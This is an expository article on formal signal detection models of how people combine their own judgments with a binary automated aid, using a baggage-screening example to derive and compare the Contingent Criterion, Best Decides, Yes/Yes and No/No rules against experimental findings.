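# Formal models of how people follow automated decision aids: Contingent Criterion, Best Decides and their rivals

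## How detection, bias and an aid's reliability are measured

An automated decision aid judges a case and passes its judgment to a person, who makes the final decision. For example, an airport screener looks at an X-ray image of a bag and decides whether it contains a knife. Software has already analysed the bag, and its judgment, which is right about 93 times in 100, appears beside the image as "knife" or "no knife". *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) put people in nearly this position. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* reports that public-transport checkpoints increasingly use AI aids for the same job. The simplest alarm in that study has two messages, "danger" and "safe".

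When a screener looking for a knife disagrees with the aid, the screener needs some way to weigh the aid's answer against what they see. Researchers have proposed several formal models of how they might do this. In the Contingent Criterion model, the screener needs less evidence to report a knife after the aid has answered Yes, and more after it has answered No. Best Decides, Yes/Yes, No/No and a few others are rules for combining the screener's finished answer with the aid's. Experimenters can use each model to calculate how well the person and the aid should do together, then compare that figure with what people achieve.

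The arithmetic comes from signal detection theory. Here, the operator is the person who makes the final decision, and the cue is the aid's answer on one trial, either Yes (signal) or No (no signal).

### Signal, noise and the criterion

Signal detection theory applies to any task in which someone uses imperfect evidence to sort cases into two kinds. By convention, the kind the person is looking for is called the signal and the other kind is called noise. In baggage screening, for example, a bag with a knife is a signal and a harmless bag is noise. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give medical diagnosis, lie detection and jury verdicts as further examples.

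Every case produces some amount of evidence in the mind of the person judging it. For the screener, this is roughly how knife-like the image looks. Bags with knives look more knife-like on average, but a knife lying edge-on may hardly show, and the ribs of an umbrella can look like a blade. So the distributions of evidence for signals and for noise overlap. The simplest version of the theory assumes both are normal with the same standard deviation. The decision maker picks a point on the evidence scale, called the criterion, and answers Yes to every case above it.

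Two proportions describe performance completely. The hit rate (HR) is the share of signals that get a Yes, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of noise cases that get a Yes. Lowering the criterion raises both rates, so hits can increase while false alarms decrease only if the curves overlap less.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

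d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

The function z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. It is 0 for 0.50, about 1 for 0.84 and about 1.5 for 0.93. For 0.16 and 0.07 it is about −1 and −1.5. Suppose a screener catches 84 of 100 bags with knives and wrongly stops 16 of 100 harmless bags. Then d′ = z(0.84) − z(0.16) = 1 − (−1) = 2. This screener is the operator in the examples from here on. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell bags with knives from harmless ones, and a d′ of 5 means that performance is close to perfect.

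The second quantity is bias, the leaning towards Yes or No. One measure of it, c, is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the two curves:

c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)]

For the screener, c = −½(1 − 1) = 0, which means no leaning towards Yes or No. Negative values mean a leaning towards Yes, and positive values a leaning towards No. The formula sometimes appears in print with different signs. The archived manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley (2017), *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, has a minus between the two z terms instead of a plus, which would make c equal to −½d′. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that some other authors drop the minus in front, so negative values then mean a leaning towards No.

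Both formulas follow from the positions of the two curves. If zero is the midpoint between their peaks, the noise curve peaks at −d′/2 and the signal curve at d′/2. The share of each curve above a criterion at c then gives z(HR) = d′/2 − c and z(FAR) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c.

The other common measure of bias is β, which is a likelihood ratio. It is the height of the signal curve at the criterion divided by the height of the noise curve at the same point. Where the curves cross, β = 1, and if signals turn up half the time and both kinds of error cost the same, a criterion placed there gives the most correct answers. Below 1 the leaning is towards Yes. The two measures are tied together by

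ln β = c · d′

This relation holds because the logarithm of a normal curve's height at a point x falls by half the squared distance from the peak. The log of the ratio of the two heights is ½(x + d′/2)² − ½(x − d′/2)², which simplifies to x·d′, and at the criterion x is c. Stanislaw and Todorov work through a case with d′ = 2 and a criterion half a standard deviation below the midpoint. The heights there are 0.1295 and 0.3521, so β is 0.37 and its logarithm is −1, which equals c·d′ (−0.5 × 2).

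The conversion matters because theory usually gives the best criterion as a value of β, while experimenters mostly report c. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a recent study of diagnostic aids, makes this conversion, dividing ln β by d′ to find where the cutoff should lie.

Counting correct answers can make one person's memory look worse than another's when only their criteria differ. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example from a memory test. One participant gets 84% right, with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 0.16. Another gets 74% right, with a hit rate of 0.98 and a false alarm rate of 0.50. Both have a d′ of 2, but the second participant has set the criterion one standard deviation lower.

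d′ separates sensitivity from bias only if the two curves are normal and have equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread "particularly suspect", and Yes-or-No answers alone are not enough to test it. If the spreads differ, d′ changes whenever bias does. This is a problem for research on aids, where the cue is supposed to change the operator's bias from one trial to the next.

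### From an aid's reliability to its sensitivity

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) treat the human and the automated system as two detectors observing the same environment, each with its own d′ and criterion. People who work with an aid usually hear about its reliability (the proportion of cases on which it is correct) rather than its d′.

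For an unbiased aid the conversion is easy. If the aid is correct on a proportion r of all cases and errs equally often on signals and on noise, its hit rate is r and its false alarm rate is 1 − r. Since z(1 − r) is just −z(r),

d′ = 2z(r)

A reliability of 93% gives a d′ of 2 × 1.48, or about 3. The aid in the running example is unbiased and has a d′ of exactly 3, so it catches 93 of 100 knives and flags 7 of 100 harmless bags. The same gain in reliability raises d′ more when the aid is already reliable. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.25, and going from 90% to 95% adds 0.73.

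If the aid leans one way, the formula breaks down, and reliability by itself does not reveal the leaning. Here are three aids, each correct on 93% of cases when half the bags contain a knife:

| Aid | HR | FAR | d′ | c | Share of Yes cues that are correct | Share of No cues that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.93 | 0.07 | 2.95 | 0 | 93% | 93% |
| Leaning towards Yes | 0.99 | 0.13 | 3.45 | −0.60 | 88% | 99% |
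| Leaning towards No | 0.87 | 0.01 | 3.45 | 0.60 | 99% | 88% |

An operator should look at the image again after a Yes from the second aid or a No from the third, since the opposite responses are nearly conclusive. The two biased aids are also more sensitive than 2z(r) suggests, because a detector with a badly placed criterion needs a higher d′ to reach 93% reliability.

When signals are rare, most of an aid's alarms can be false even if it is usually correct. Suppose only 20 bags in 1,000 contain a knife. The unbiased aid is still correct 93% of the time, but it produces about 19 correct alarms and 69 false ones, so roughly four alarms in five are wrong. A device that answered No to every bag would be 98% reliable but would miss every knife.

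The positive predictive value is the share of an aid's alarms that are correct. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter on research into security screening, cites several studies in which people complied more with an automated system as this value rose. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley wrote that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect a system, and that this often happens because designers set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the event is. Most of the experiments behind the models avoid this complication by using an unbiased aid and equal numbers of signal and noise trials.

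### The standard experiment

In the usual design, the same people do the task both with and without the aid. In Bartlett and McCarley's version, participants judged whether a pattern of dots was mostly orange or mostly blue. After practice, they did 100 trials unaided and 100 aided, and the order of the blocks varied between participants. The instructions gave the aid's reliability as 93% and left participants free to disagree with it.

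The aid in such a study doesn't have to analyse the pictures. On each trial, Bartlett and McCarley's program drew a random number from a normal distribution centred on 1.5 if the correct answer was orange and on −1.5 if it was blue. The program answered "orange" if the number was positive and "blue" if it was negative. Because the experimenters had chosen these distributions, they knew the aid's d′ exactly.

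This method also makes the aid's mistakes independent of the participant's, so a picture that is hard for the person is no harder for the aid. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) make the same assumption in their calculations in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. The mistakes of real aids may not be independent. If the software tends to miss the same knives as the screener, its advice is generally worth less than the models predict.

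The unaided block gives the operator's own d′. A model uses this and the aid's d′ to predict the aided sensitivity, which is the d′ computed from the operator's final answers when the aid is present. This quantity is slightly artificial, because the final answers come from two sources of evidence and perhaps from two different criteria. Meyer and Kuchar treat it as the sensitivity that a single detector would need to reach the same hit and false alarm rates. The models usually assume that the operator perceives as well with the aid as without it.

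Someone who catches all 50 signals in a block has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. To avoid this, Bartlett and McCarley add half a response to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections). The perfect hit rate becomes 50.5/51, which gives a z of 2.33. With 50 trials of each kind, the highest possible d′ is therefore about 4.7.

People can use an aid in different ways and reach the same aided sensitivity, so predicting that sensitivity is not enough to identify how someone uses the aid. In the running example, the operator has d′ = 2 and the aid has d′ = 3. Suppose one operator defers to the aid, adopting its answer outright, on a random 58% of trials and judges alone on the rest. Another never defers, but lowers the criterion to c = −0.31 after a Yes from the aid and raises it to 0.31 after a No. Both reach an aided d′ of 2.5.

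To tell the two operators apart, the experimenter calculates each one's bias, c, separately for each of the aid's cues. After a Yes cue, c is about −0.93 for the operator who defers to the aid and −0.31 for the other, where 0 is neutral. The same comparison can provide evidence against a model that predicted the right d′ by luck.

Bartlett and McCarley point out that any tendency to agree with the aid will make an operator's measured bias after each cue shift toward that cue. A shift in the expected direction is therefore weak evidence for any particular model, and its size also has to match the model's prediction.

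Studies in this literature often report a 95% highest density interval. Given the data, the quantity being estimated has a 95% probability of lying in this range, and every value inside the range is more probable than any value outside it. Bartlett and McCarley call a difference credible when the interval for that difference excludes zero.

### Disuse, misuse and efficiency

Parasuraman and Riley introduced the field's terms for two errors in using automation. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, and misuse is relying on it too much. In the formal models, disuse means giving the aid less weight than its reliability warrants, and misuse means giving it more. An operator who ignores a nearly random aid therefore loses almost nothing, while one who gives moderate weight to an excellent aid may still be seriously underusing it.

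Meyer and Kuchar calculated how the pair's performance changes with the weight the operator gives the aid. Too little weight lowers performance towards that of the operator working alone, so a pair with a very good aid can do worse than the aid would by itself. Too much weight moves performance towards that of the aid working alone, so an operator with a poor aid can do worse than with no aid.

Efficiency is how close aided sensitivity comes to the best sensitivity attainable by combining the operator's and the aid's information. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) measures it by comparing people's aided performance with that predicted for an optimal strategy. The best attainable sensitivity depends on what the aid reports, since a Yes or No carries less information than a report of how strong the evidence was.

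In the running example, an operator who ignores the aid has a d′ of 2, and one who copies it every time has a d′ of 3. The best achievable d′ is above 3, because the operator sometimes has clear evidence about a bag that the aid gets wrong. An operator who reaches an aided d′ of 2.5 does better than when working alone, but worse than by copying the aid every time.

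## The Contingent Criterion model: a different criterion for each answer from the aid

To do better than the aid alone, the screener has to overrule it on the right bags. The Contingent Criterion model is a rule for choosing them. Robinson and Sorkin proposed it in 1985, in *A contingent criterion model of computer assisted detection*. The aid answers first, and the screener then judges the image against a low criterion after a Yes and a high one after a No. A faint blade-like shadow is therefore enough for the screener to report a knife if the aid has flagged the bag, but not if the aid has cleared it.

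In many jobs, the aid responds before the person does. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyse automated factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms, where software monitors a process and alerts a person when something looks abnormal. The person may then examine the data, confirm or reject the alarm, and act. Sorkin and Woods treat the software and the person as two detectors monitoring noisy channels, whose noise may be partly correlated.

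Engineers call this a tandem arrangement, because the last decision maker sees both the case and the previous one's answer. In a parallel arrangement, each party judges the case on its own and a fixed rule combines the answers. Meyer and Kuchar cite a proof by Papastavrou and Athans (1992) that a tandem arrangement is always at least as good as a parallel one if every member makes the best use of its information. So no one working with a Yes-or-No aid can do better than an operator who follows the Contingent Criterion model perfectly.

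### Deriving the two criteria

Suppose first that the operator has no aid and that both kinds of error cost the same. To be right as often as possible, the operator should answer Yes whenever a signal is more probable than noise, given the evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a signal after looking are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. If p is the probability of a signal beforehand, the operator should say Yes when

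[p / (1 − p)] × likelihood ratio > 1

So β, the likelihood ratio at the criterion, should be (1 − p)/p, which is 1 when half the bags contain a knife.

An answer from the aid changes the probability of a signal before the operator has weighed the image. The same rule then applies with the new probability in place of p:

β(after cue) = [1 − p(signal | cue)] / p(signal | cue)

After a Yes, p(signal | cue) is the aid's positive predictive value. Applying Bayes' theorem again expresses both criteria through the aid's own hit and false alarm rates:

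β(after Yes) = [(1 − p)/p] × FAR(aid) / HR(aid)

β(after No) = [(1 − p)/p] × [1 − FAR(aid)] / [1 − HR(aid)]

In the running example, half the bags contain a knife, and the aid has a hit rate of 0.933 and a false-alarm rate of 0.067. β should therefore be 0.067/0.933, or 0.072, after a Yes and 0.933/0.067, or about 14, after a No. The natural logarithms of these values are −2.64 and 2.64. Dividing them by the screener's d′ of 2 gives the criterion's position on the evidence scale, which should be c = −1.32 after a Yes and c = 1.32 after a No.

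These criteria are extreme. The noise curve peaks at −1, so after a Yes the criterion lies below the typical harmless bag. The screener should report a knife even if a flagged bag looks a little less suspicious than a typical harmless bag, and should let a cleared bag through even if it looks a little more suspicious than a typical bag with a knife.

Shifting the criterion amounts to adding the aid's evidence to the screener's own. Let x be how knife-like the bag looks, measured from the midpoint between the curves. Because d′ = 2, the image adds 2x to the log odds of a knife. The aid's Yes adds 2.64 and its No subtracts 2.64. The screener should report a knife when the total is above zero, which happens when x is above −1.32 after a Yes or above 1.32 after a No.

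### What the size of the shift depends on

The optimal shift is the distance between the two criteria. On the log β scale it is 5.27 in the running example, and in general its size is

ln β(after No) − ln β(after Yes) = ln {HR(aid) × [1 − FAR(aid)] / (FAR(aid) × [1 − HR(aid)])}

The prior probability and the relative cost of the two errors both drop out, because each multiplies both values of β by the same factor. Meyer and Kuchar credit Murrell (1977) with observing that the optimal difference depends only on the aid, not on the payoffs or the operator's ability.

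Rare signals therefore raise both criteria without changing the distance between them. If only 20 bags in 1,000 contain a knife, the screener's criterion should be 1.95 when working alone, 0.63 after the aid says Yes and 3.26 after it says No. The last two are still 2.64 apart, as −1.32 and 1.32 were. But the screener should lean towards No even when the aid has flagged the bag, because about four in five alarms are false.

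The model treats unequal costs similarly. Meyer and Kuchar take an operator and an aid who both have a d′ of 1, with the aid leaning towards Yes (c = −0.3) and a false alarm costing half as much as a miss. Working alone, the operator should set the criterion at −0.69. An alert should move it to −1.32 (the match with the running example is a coincidence), and the absence of an alert should move it to 0.31. The second move is larger because the aid's lean towards Yes makes its No stronger evidence than its Yes.

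The operator's sensitivity affects the size of the shift only when the shift is measured in c. With the same aid, a screener with a d′ of 1 would need criteria at ±2.64, twice as far from zero as those of a screener with a d′ of 2. The images provide weaker evidence to the less sensitive screener, so it takes a more unusual image to outweigh the aid. Two people with different sensitivities can therefore give the aid the same weight and still show different shifts in c.

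### How well the pair does

The pair's hit rate is an average of two hit rates, one for each cue. Among bags with knives, the aid's own hit rate determines how often each cue appears. Harmless bags work the same way with the aid's false alarm rate:

HR(pair) = HR(aid) × HR(after Yes) + [1 − HR(aid)] × HR(after No)

FAR(pair) = FAR(aid) × FAR(after Yes) + [1 − FAR(aid)] × FAR(after No)

The archived manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley has a misprint in the second line, where the weight in brackets is one minus the operator's false alarm rate. It should be one minus the aid's false alarm rate, as in *Online Supplement 1: Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*. The operator's rates come from the two normal curves. After each cue, the hit rate is Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a distance back into a proportion.

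Now take 1,000 bags with knives. The aid flags 933 of them. With the criterion at −1.32 the screener agrees about 924 times and wrongly overrules the aid about 9 times. The aid misses the other 67. With the criterion at 1.32 the screener still finds about 25 of those, because some of the knives are too obvious to ignore. The pair catches 949, for a hit rate of 0.949. The harmless bags are a mirror image, so the false alarm rate is 0.051, and

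d′ = z(0.949) − z(0.051) = 3.27

The pair is right about 94.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the aid alone and 84% for the screener alone. Adding a fairly good human judge who uses the aid perfectly therefore removes about a quarter of the aid's errors. Most of the remaining errors occur on bags where the aid is wrong and the image isn't clear enough for the screener to tell.

Meyer and Kuchar repeated this calculation for many pairs of sensitivities. When the operator and aid both have a d′ of 1, the best aided d′ is about 1.3. If the operator's d′ stays at 1, the best aided d′ is about 1.08 with an aid whose d′ is 0.5 and about 2.06 with an aid whose d′ is 2. A much weaker partner adds little to the stronger one's sensitivity, whether the weaker partner is the human or the machine.

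They then looked for a formula that would give these values without the full calculation. With d′H for the operator and d′A for the aid, the one they settled on is

d′(pair) ≈ √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 · d′H · d′A)

Without its last term, this formula would give the best sensitivity attainable if the aid reported exactly how strong its evidence was. The last term lowers that sensitivity because the aid reports only Yes or No. Meyer and Kuchar chose the term's coefficient by fitting it to their computed values, and the best fit, 0.3024, accounted for 99.7% of the variance in those values.

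For the running example, the formula gives √(4 + 9 − 1.8), or 3.35, slightly above the exact 3.27. The exact value is 0.27 higher than the aid's sensitivity of 3. If the screener also had a sensitivity of 3, the exact value would be 3.89, a gain of 0.89 over either member alone. When one member's d′ is less than 0.3 times the other's, the formula wrongly puts the pair below the better member, which can't happen if the operator uses the aid optimally. For example, it gives 0.99 for an operator with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 0.2.

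### Setting the aid's own criterion

So far the aid has been unbiased, but its designer can usually choose where its criterion lies. Designers usually set an alarm to make its own hit and false alarm rates as good as possible. Sorkin and Woods show that this doesn't give the best performance for the alarm and the person together, and that their joint performance depends heavily on how the person monitors.

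Suppose a screener has time to examine only the flagged bags and waves the rest through. The screener can't catch any knife that the aid misses, so the pair's hit rate can't exceed 93%. With the best criterion for the flagged bags, the pair is right 94.1% of the time. Lowering the aid's criterion from 0 to −0.25 reduces the aid's own accuracy from 93.3% to 92.7%, but it raises the pair's accuracy to 94.3% because fewer knives get past unexamined.

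That gain is tiny. When half the bags contain knives, the neutral aid was already the best choice for a screener who examines every bag and uses both criteria correctly. Sorkin and Woods still expect large gains from adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload. This seems plausible for operators who have other work to do, but it goes beyond the basic model, in which people can examine every case equally well.

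### Shifts that are too small or too large

An operator can follow the Contingent Criterion model without doing so optimally. In the sluggish version, the criterion moves in the right direction after each cue but not far enough. Meyer and Kuchar describe this with the ratio of the operator's actual shift in log β to the optimal shift, which they interpret as trust. A ratio of 1 means the operator trusts the aid as much as it deserves, a lower ratio means too little trust, and a higher ratio means too much.

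The table applies this ratio to the screener with a d′ of 2, first with the usual aid and then with a poor one whose d′ is 1.

| Actual shift ÷ optimal shift | Aided d′ with the good aid (d′ = 3) | Aided d′ with the poor aid (d′ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the aid) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.53 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 2.95 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 3.27 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 3.05 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.76 |

With the good aid, even a screener who makes half the optimal criterion shift does slightly worse than the aid would alone. Shifting too far reduces performance much less, and a screener who makes three times the optimal shift still matches the aid's own d′ of 3.

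With the poor aid, by contrast, underuse loses at most 0.16, which is the most the aid can add, while shifting three times too far lowers the screener to 1.76, below the unaided 2. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that when the two sensitivities are very different, only a narrow range of trust gives any benefit over the better member alone, so small mistakes about how much to trust the aid can eliminate that benefit. When the sensitivities are similar, there is far more room for error.

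### How far people moved their criteria

Psychologists had reason to expect, before anyone tested the model, that people would shift their criterion too little. Signal detection theory also gives the best criterion when signals are rare or when one kind of error is worse than the other, and people working without an aid generally adjust their criterion too little in either case. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar list examples from 1960s laboratory studies, industrial inspection, the reading of dental X-rays and military target detection.

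Ingleby found the same thing in 1974, when participants listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated whether one was likely. Over three experiments, Ingleby varied how easy the sound was to hear, how valid the cue was and where the cue's own criterion lay. People used different criteria for the different cues, but the difference was clearly smaller than it should have been. In one condition with a highly valid cue, however, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound and rely too much on the cue, even though the sound alone was still the better source.

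Murrell's participants looked for a slightly longer line among 16 lines arranged in four groups. Some cues indicated only that a long line might be present, and others indicated which group it was in. Meyer and Kuchar report that people again shifted their criterion less than they should have, and that they benefited only from the cues that gave a location. Location cues can improve the evidence itself by showing people where to look, an effect that the Contingent Criterion model leaves out.

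Later experiments put the aid in settings closer to real work. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* (Elvers and Elrif, 1997), participants and an automated alarm monitored a system for abnormal states while the participants also did an easy or difficult tracking task. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students ran a simulated production line with a binary warning indicator. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) examines an aid for telling friends from enemies. According to Bartlett and McCarley, participants' criteria in all three studies moved in the expected direction but less than the optimal model requires.

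Botzer, Meyer and Parmet (2013) tested whether people rely on an aid more when the task takes more effort. Their participants judged whether items on a screen were intact or faulty from patterns of light and dark areas, and low contrast made some judgments more laborious. According to Meyer and Kuchar, the extra effort made no difference to how strongly people responded to the cues. People did respond more strongly to more valid cues, but still less strongly than the cues' validity warranted.

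Studies of quite different tasks therefore consistently find that people shift their criterion too little when the aid is good. But Meyer's experiment also included warnings that were unrelated to the state of the system, and the students kept responding to them until the end. They found these warnings particularly hard to ignore when the display integrated them with the information they had to judge.

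This is hard to explain with the simplest sluggish model. The optimal shift for a worthless aid is zero, so someone who always made, for example, 40% of the optimal shift would ignore a worthless warning completely. Meyer and Kuchar read the literature as showing that people give too much weight to invalid aids and too little to valid ones. That looks more like a response that varies too little with the aid's quality, perhaps because people misjudge how good the aid is or have a habit of going along with it to a moderate degree.

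### Objections to the model

Bartlett and McCarley accept that people use aids suboptimally, but they doubt that the early experiments show people moving a criterion, because occasionally deferring to the aid would also shift the measured bias. In the running example, suppose the screener keeps the criterion at 0 but copies the aid on a random one in five trials. After a Yes from the aid, 20% of the screener's answers are automatically Yes, and the screener's usual rates apply to the rest. The hit rate after a Yes is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.84, or 0.87, and the false alarm rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.16, or 0.33. These rates give a bias of c = −0.35. An experimenter who assumed the Contingent Criterion model would wrongly conclude that the screener had made about a quarter of the optimal shift.

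Their other complaint is that the sluggish model predicts too little. The optimal model fixes both criteria in advance, so it gives one definite aided d′, which for the screener is 3.27. The sluggish model lets the criteria be anywhere, so results of 2.1 and 3.2 both fit it. A designer can learn from it that the pair will fall short of the optimum, but not how much the aid will help. An experimenter can estimate the criteria from people's answers after each cue, as Bartlett and McCarley went on to do, but those estimates describe what people did without predicting it.

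I think the model could be reasonably defended if the ratio of actual to optimal shift were stable, because researchers could then measure it in one task and use it to predict performance in another. The results with worthless warnings are evidence against a single ratio for all aids, but perhaps not against a ratio that is stable across aids of similar quality.

The operator's sensitivity may also differ with and without the aid, although the models usually assume that it doesn't. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto (1995) in which people seemed to have a different sensitivity when an alert was present, possibly because they looked more carefully. Ingleby's participants may have listened less carefully when they had an excellent cue. Such changes in attention could raise or lower the pair's d′ for reasons unrelated to the criteria.

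### When the operator and the aid make the same mistakes

The model adds the aid's evidence to the operator's, which is correct only if their errors are independent. That is, among bags with knives, how suspicious a bag looks to the screener must be unrelated to whether the aid flagged it, and the same must hold among harmless bags. Meyer and Kuchar, who assume this, say their estimates of the benefit are probably too high.

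Overlap between the operator's evidence and the aid's reduces the operator's main contribution, which is to find targets that the aid misses. In the running example, the screener finds about 38% of the knives that the aid misses. If the random variation in the screener's evidence has a correlation of 0.5 with the variation in the aid's, a knife that the aid misses usually looks harmless to the screener too. With the criterion still at 1.32, the screener then finds only about 7% of these knives, and the pair's d′ falls to about 3, which is no better than the aid alone.

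Elvers and Elrif tested people with an alarm whose information was independent of theirs, partly shared or the same. The pair's sensitivity fell as the overlap grew. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the overlap was large, which Elvers and Elrif thought was probably the more common situation in real life.

Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues studied the question again in *The Effect of Correlated Observations on Human-Automation Interaction in a Signal Detection Task* (2022). Their participants judged numbers with and without an aid, whose observations were correlated with the participant's own in one group but not in the other. The Contingent Criterion model described performance accurately in both groups, and correlation had no effect on how efficiently people used the aid overall. The two experiments are compatible, because shared information can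 lower both the pair's sensitivity and the highest sensitivity the pair could reach, so that people still come just as close to that maximum.

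## Best Decides, Yes/Yes, No/No and other rules for combining two finished answers

In the Contingent Criterion model, the screener knows the aid's answer when judging the image. In other models, the screener and the aid each reach a Yes or No answer, and a rule then combines the two into one. Several of these rules come from research on people making joint decisions, with the aid taking the place of a human partner.

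Rules that combine two finished answers make the same predictions whether the aid answers before or after the person. Bartlett and McCarley showed the aid's judgment before the picture partly because the Contingent Criterion model assumes that order.

A finished answer leaves out how strong the evidence was. Among 1,000 bags with knives and 1,000 harmless bags, a screener working alone would stop 204 that the aid clears, 56 with knives and 148 harmless. A rule that uses only finished answers has to treat these 204 bags alike, because the screener's answer is Yes and the aid's is No for all of them. A screener with the optimal criterion of 1.32 would stop only the 35 or so that look most likely to contain a knife, and about 25 of those do.

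### Four ways to settle a disagreement

The screener and the aid agree on about 80% of bags, and every rule in this section keeps their shared answer. The rules differ only on bags that the aid flags and the screener would pass, or that the aid clears and the screener would stop.

When the aid and the screener disagree about a bag, a fixed rule can always use the aid's answer, always use the screener's, always let the bag through or always stop it. Best Decides uses the answer from whichever of the two is more accurate. Yes/Yes lets every disputed bag through, and No/No stops every disputed bag. Coin Flip and Probability Matching settle disagreements by chance.

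The four unvarying rules are also extreme cases of the Contingent Criterion model. A screener who never stops a bag the aid has cleared acts as if the criterion after a No were infinitely high. So none of these rules can do better than the best pair of criteria, which gives a d′ of 3.27 in the running example.

### Best Decides

Under Best Decides, the more sensitive member of the pair makes every decision:

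d′(pair) = max[d′(operator), d′(aid)]

The aid has a d′ of 3 and the screener a d′ of 2. Under Best Decides, the pair always gives the aid's answer, so the pair's d′ is also 3 and the screener's answer has no effect.

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested this idea on pairs of people. They called it the "behaviour and feedback" model because it assumes that the partners learn from feedback which of them is more accurate and then use that person's answers. The name Best Decides appears in *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* (Migdał, Rączaszek-Leonardi and colleagues, 2011), which extends the models from pairs to groups of any size.

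An operator who follows this rule needs to know only who is better, not by how much. This takes far less learning than the Contingent Criterion model requires, but it still takes some. Only disagreements help, because when the screener and the aid agree, both are right or both are wrong. In 50 bags, half of them with knives, the two would disagree about ten times, and the aid would be right in about seven of those cases. In exactly ten disagreements, the aid would be right more often than the screener 89% of the time. A short practice session would therefore usually be enough if someone told the screener the right answers, but at a real checkpoint a screener seldom hears about a knife that got through.

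The model predicts all-or-nothing behaviour. When the aid is better, the operator says Yes after every Yes and No after every No, so the bias c is −∞ after a Yes and +∞ after a No. When the operator is better, they ignore the aid, and c is the same as it would be without it. If engineers improved an aid's d′ from 1.9 to 2.1, the model predicts that an operator whose own d′ is 2.0 would switch from ignoring the aid to copying it.

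The pair also does no better than the aid alone, but often no rule for combining two finished answers would do better. When the screener and the aid disagree, the aid is right about 73% of the time. If half the bags contain knives and both kinds of error are equally bad, siding with the aid every time gives 93.3% correct answers, the most that any rule for combining finished answers can achieve.

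Bahrami and colleagues found that pairs of people could do better than this when they could talk. On each trial, both members saw two brief displays of six striped patches. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the others, and each person chose the display they thought contained it. If they disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer, and then both learned which display was correct. The experimenters measured sensitivity by how steeply the share of "second display" answers rose with the difference in contrast.

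In the first experiment, 15 pairs with fairly similar members were on average more sensitive than their better member. Best Decides can't explain this result, because under that rule a pair is never more sensitive than its better member. Bahrami and colleagues favoured the explanation that the partners told each other how confident they were, which a bare Yes or No doesn't convey.

Fourteen pairs then did the same task without talking and could share only their choices. When they disagreed, the computer randomly picked one member, who knew the partner's choice, to make the final decision. Both still learned the right answer afterwards. These pairs did about as well as their better member, as Best Decides predicts. In another version, 11 pairs could talk but never learned the right answers. Like the earlier pairs who talked, they did better than their better member.

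The experiment without conversation most resembles working with a Yes-or-No aid, since the person deciding has their own evidence and only the other person's bare answer. If the partners were about equally sensitive, the person deciding could have done better than either partner alone by giving way only when unsure. The pairs didn't do better, but this is only weak evidence that they were following Best Decides, which would have required the weaker partner to give way every time the computer picked them to decide.

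Pairs can also do worse than Best Decides. In another experiment, Bahrami and colleagues added visual noise to one or both members' displays on randomly chosen trials. When only one member's display was noisy, pairs no longer reliably did better than their better member. Most pairs did worse than their better member alone when one member was less than about 40% as sensitive as the other. Bahrami and colleagues concluded that people with very different sensitivities should leave the decision to the better one. The participants could hardly have done this, because they weren't told about the noise.

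Denkiewicz, Rączaszek-Leonardi and colleagues (2013), in *Information-Sharing in Three Interacting Minds Solving a Simple Perceptual Task*, ran a similar experiment with 15 groups of three. The groups could discuss their answers freely, and on average they reached 93% of their best member's sensitivity, which was statistically indistinguishable from the Best Decides prediction. Majority voting predicted this average equally well, but it predicted individual decisions better. Of 288 group decisions, about 255 matched the majority's answer and about 219 matched the best member's.

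A screener and an aid cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote, because there are only two of them. Best Decides is a simple standard, but it is hard to reach with a good aid. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, summarise earlier research as showing that people with highly reliable automation perform better than they would alone, but worse than they would if they depended on it completely.

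### Yes/Yes and No/No

Under the Yes/Yes rule, the pair says Yes only if both members say Yes, so either member can clear a bag by saying No. Under the No/No rule, the pair says No only if both members say No, so either can stop a bag by saying Yes.

Bartlett and McCarley credit both rules to Pollack and Madans, who published *On the performance of a combination of detectors* in 1964. Wickens and Colcombe call that paper the first study of how people and automation perform as a team.

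If the two members' errors are independent, the pair's rates are simple products. For Yes/Yes,

HR(pair) = HR(operator) × HR(aid)

FAR(pair) = FAR(operator) × FAR(aid)

For No/No, the same multiplication applies to the No answers:

HR(pair) = 1 − [1 − HR(operator)] × [1 − HR(aid)]

FAR(pair) = 1 − [1 − FAR(operator)] × [1 − FAR(aid)]

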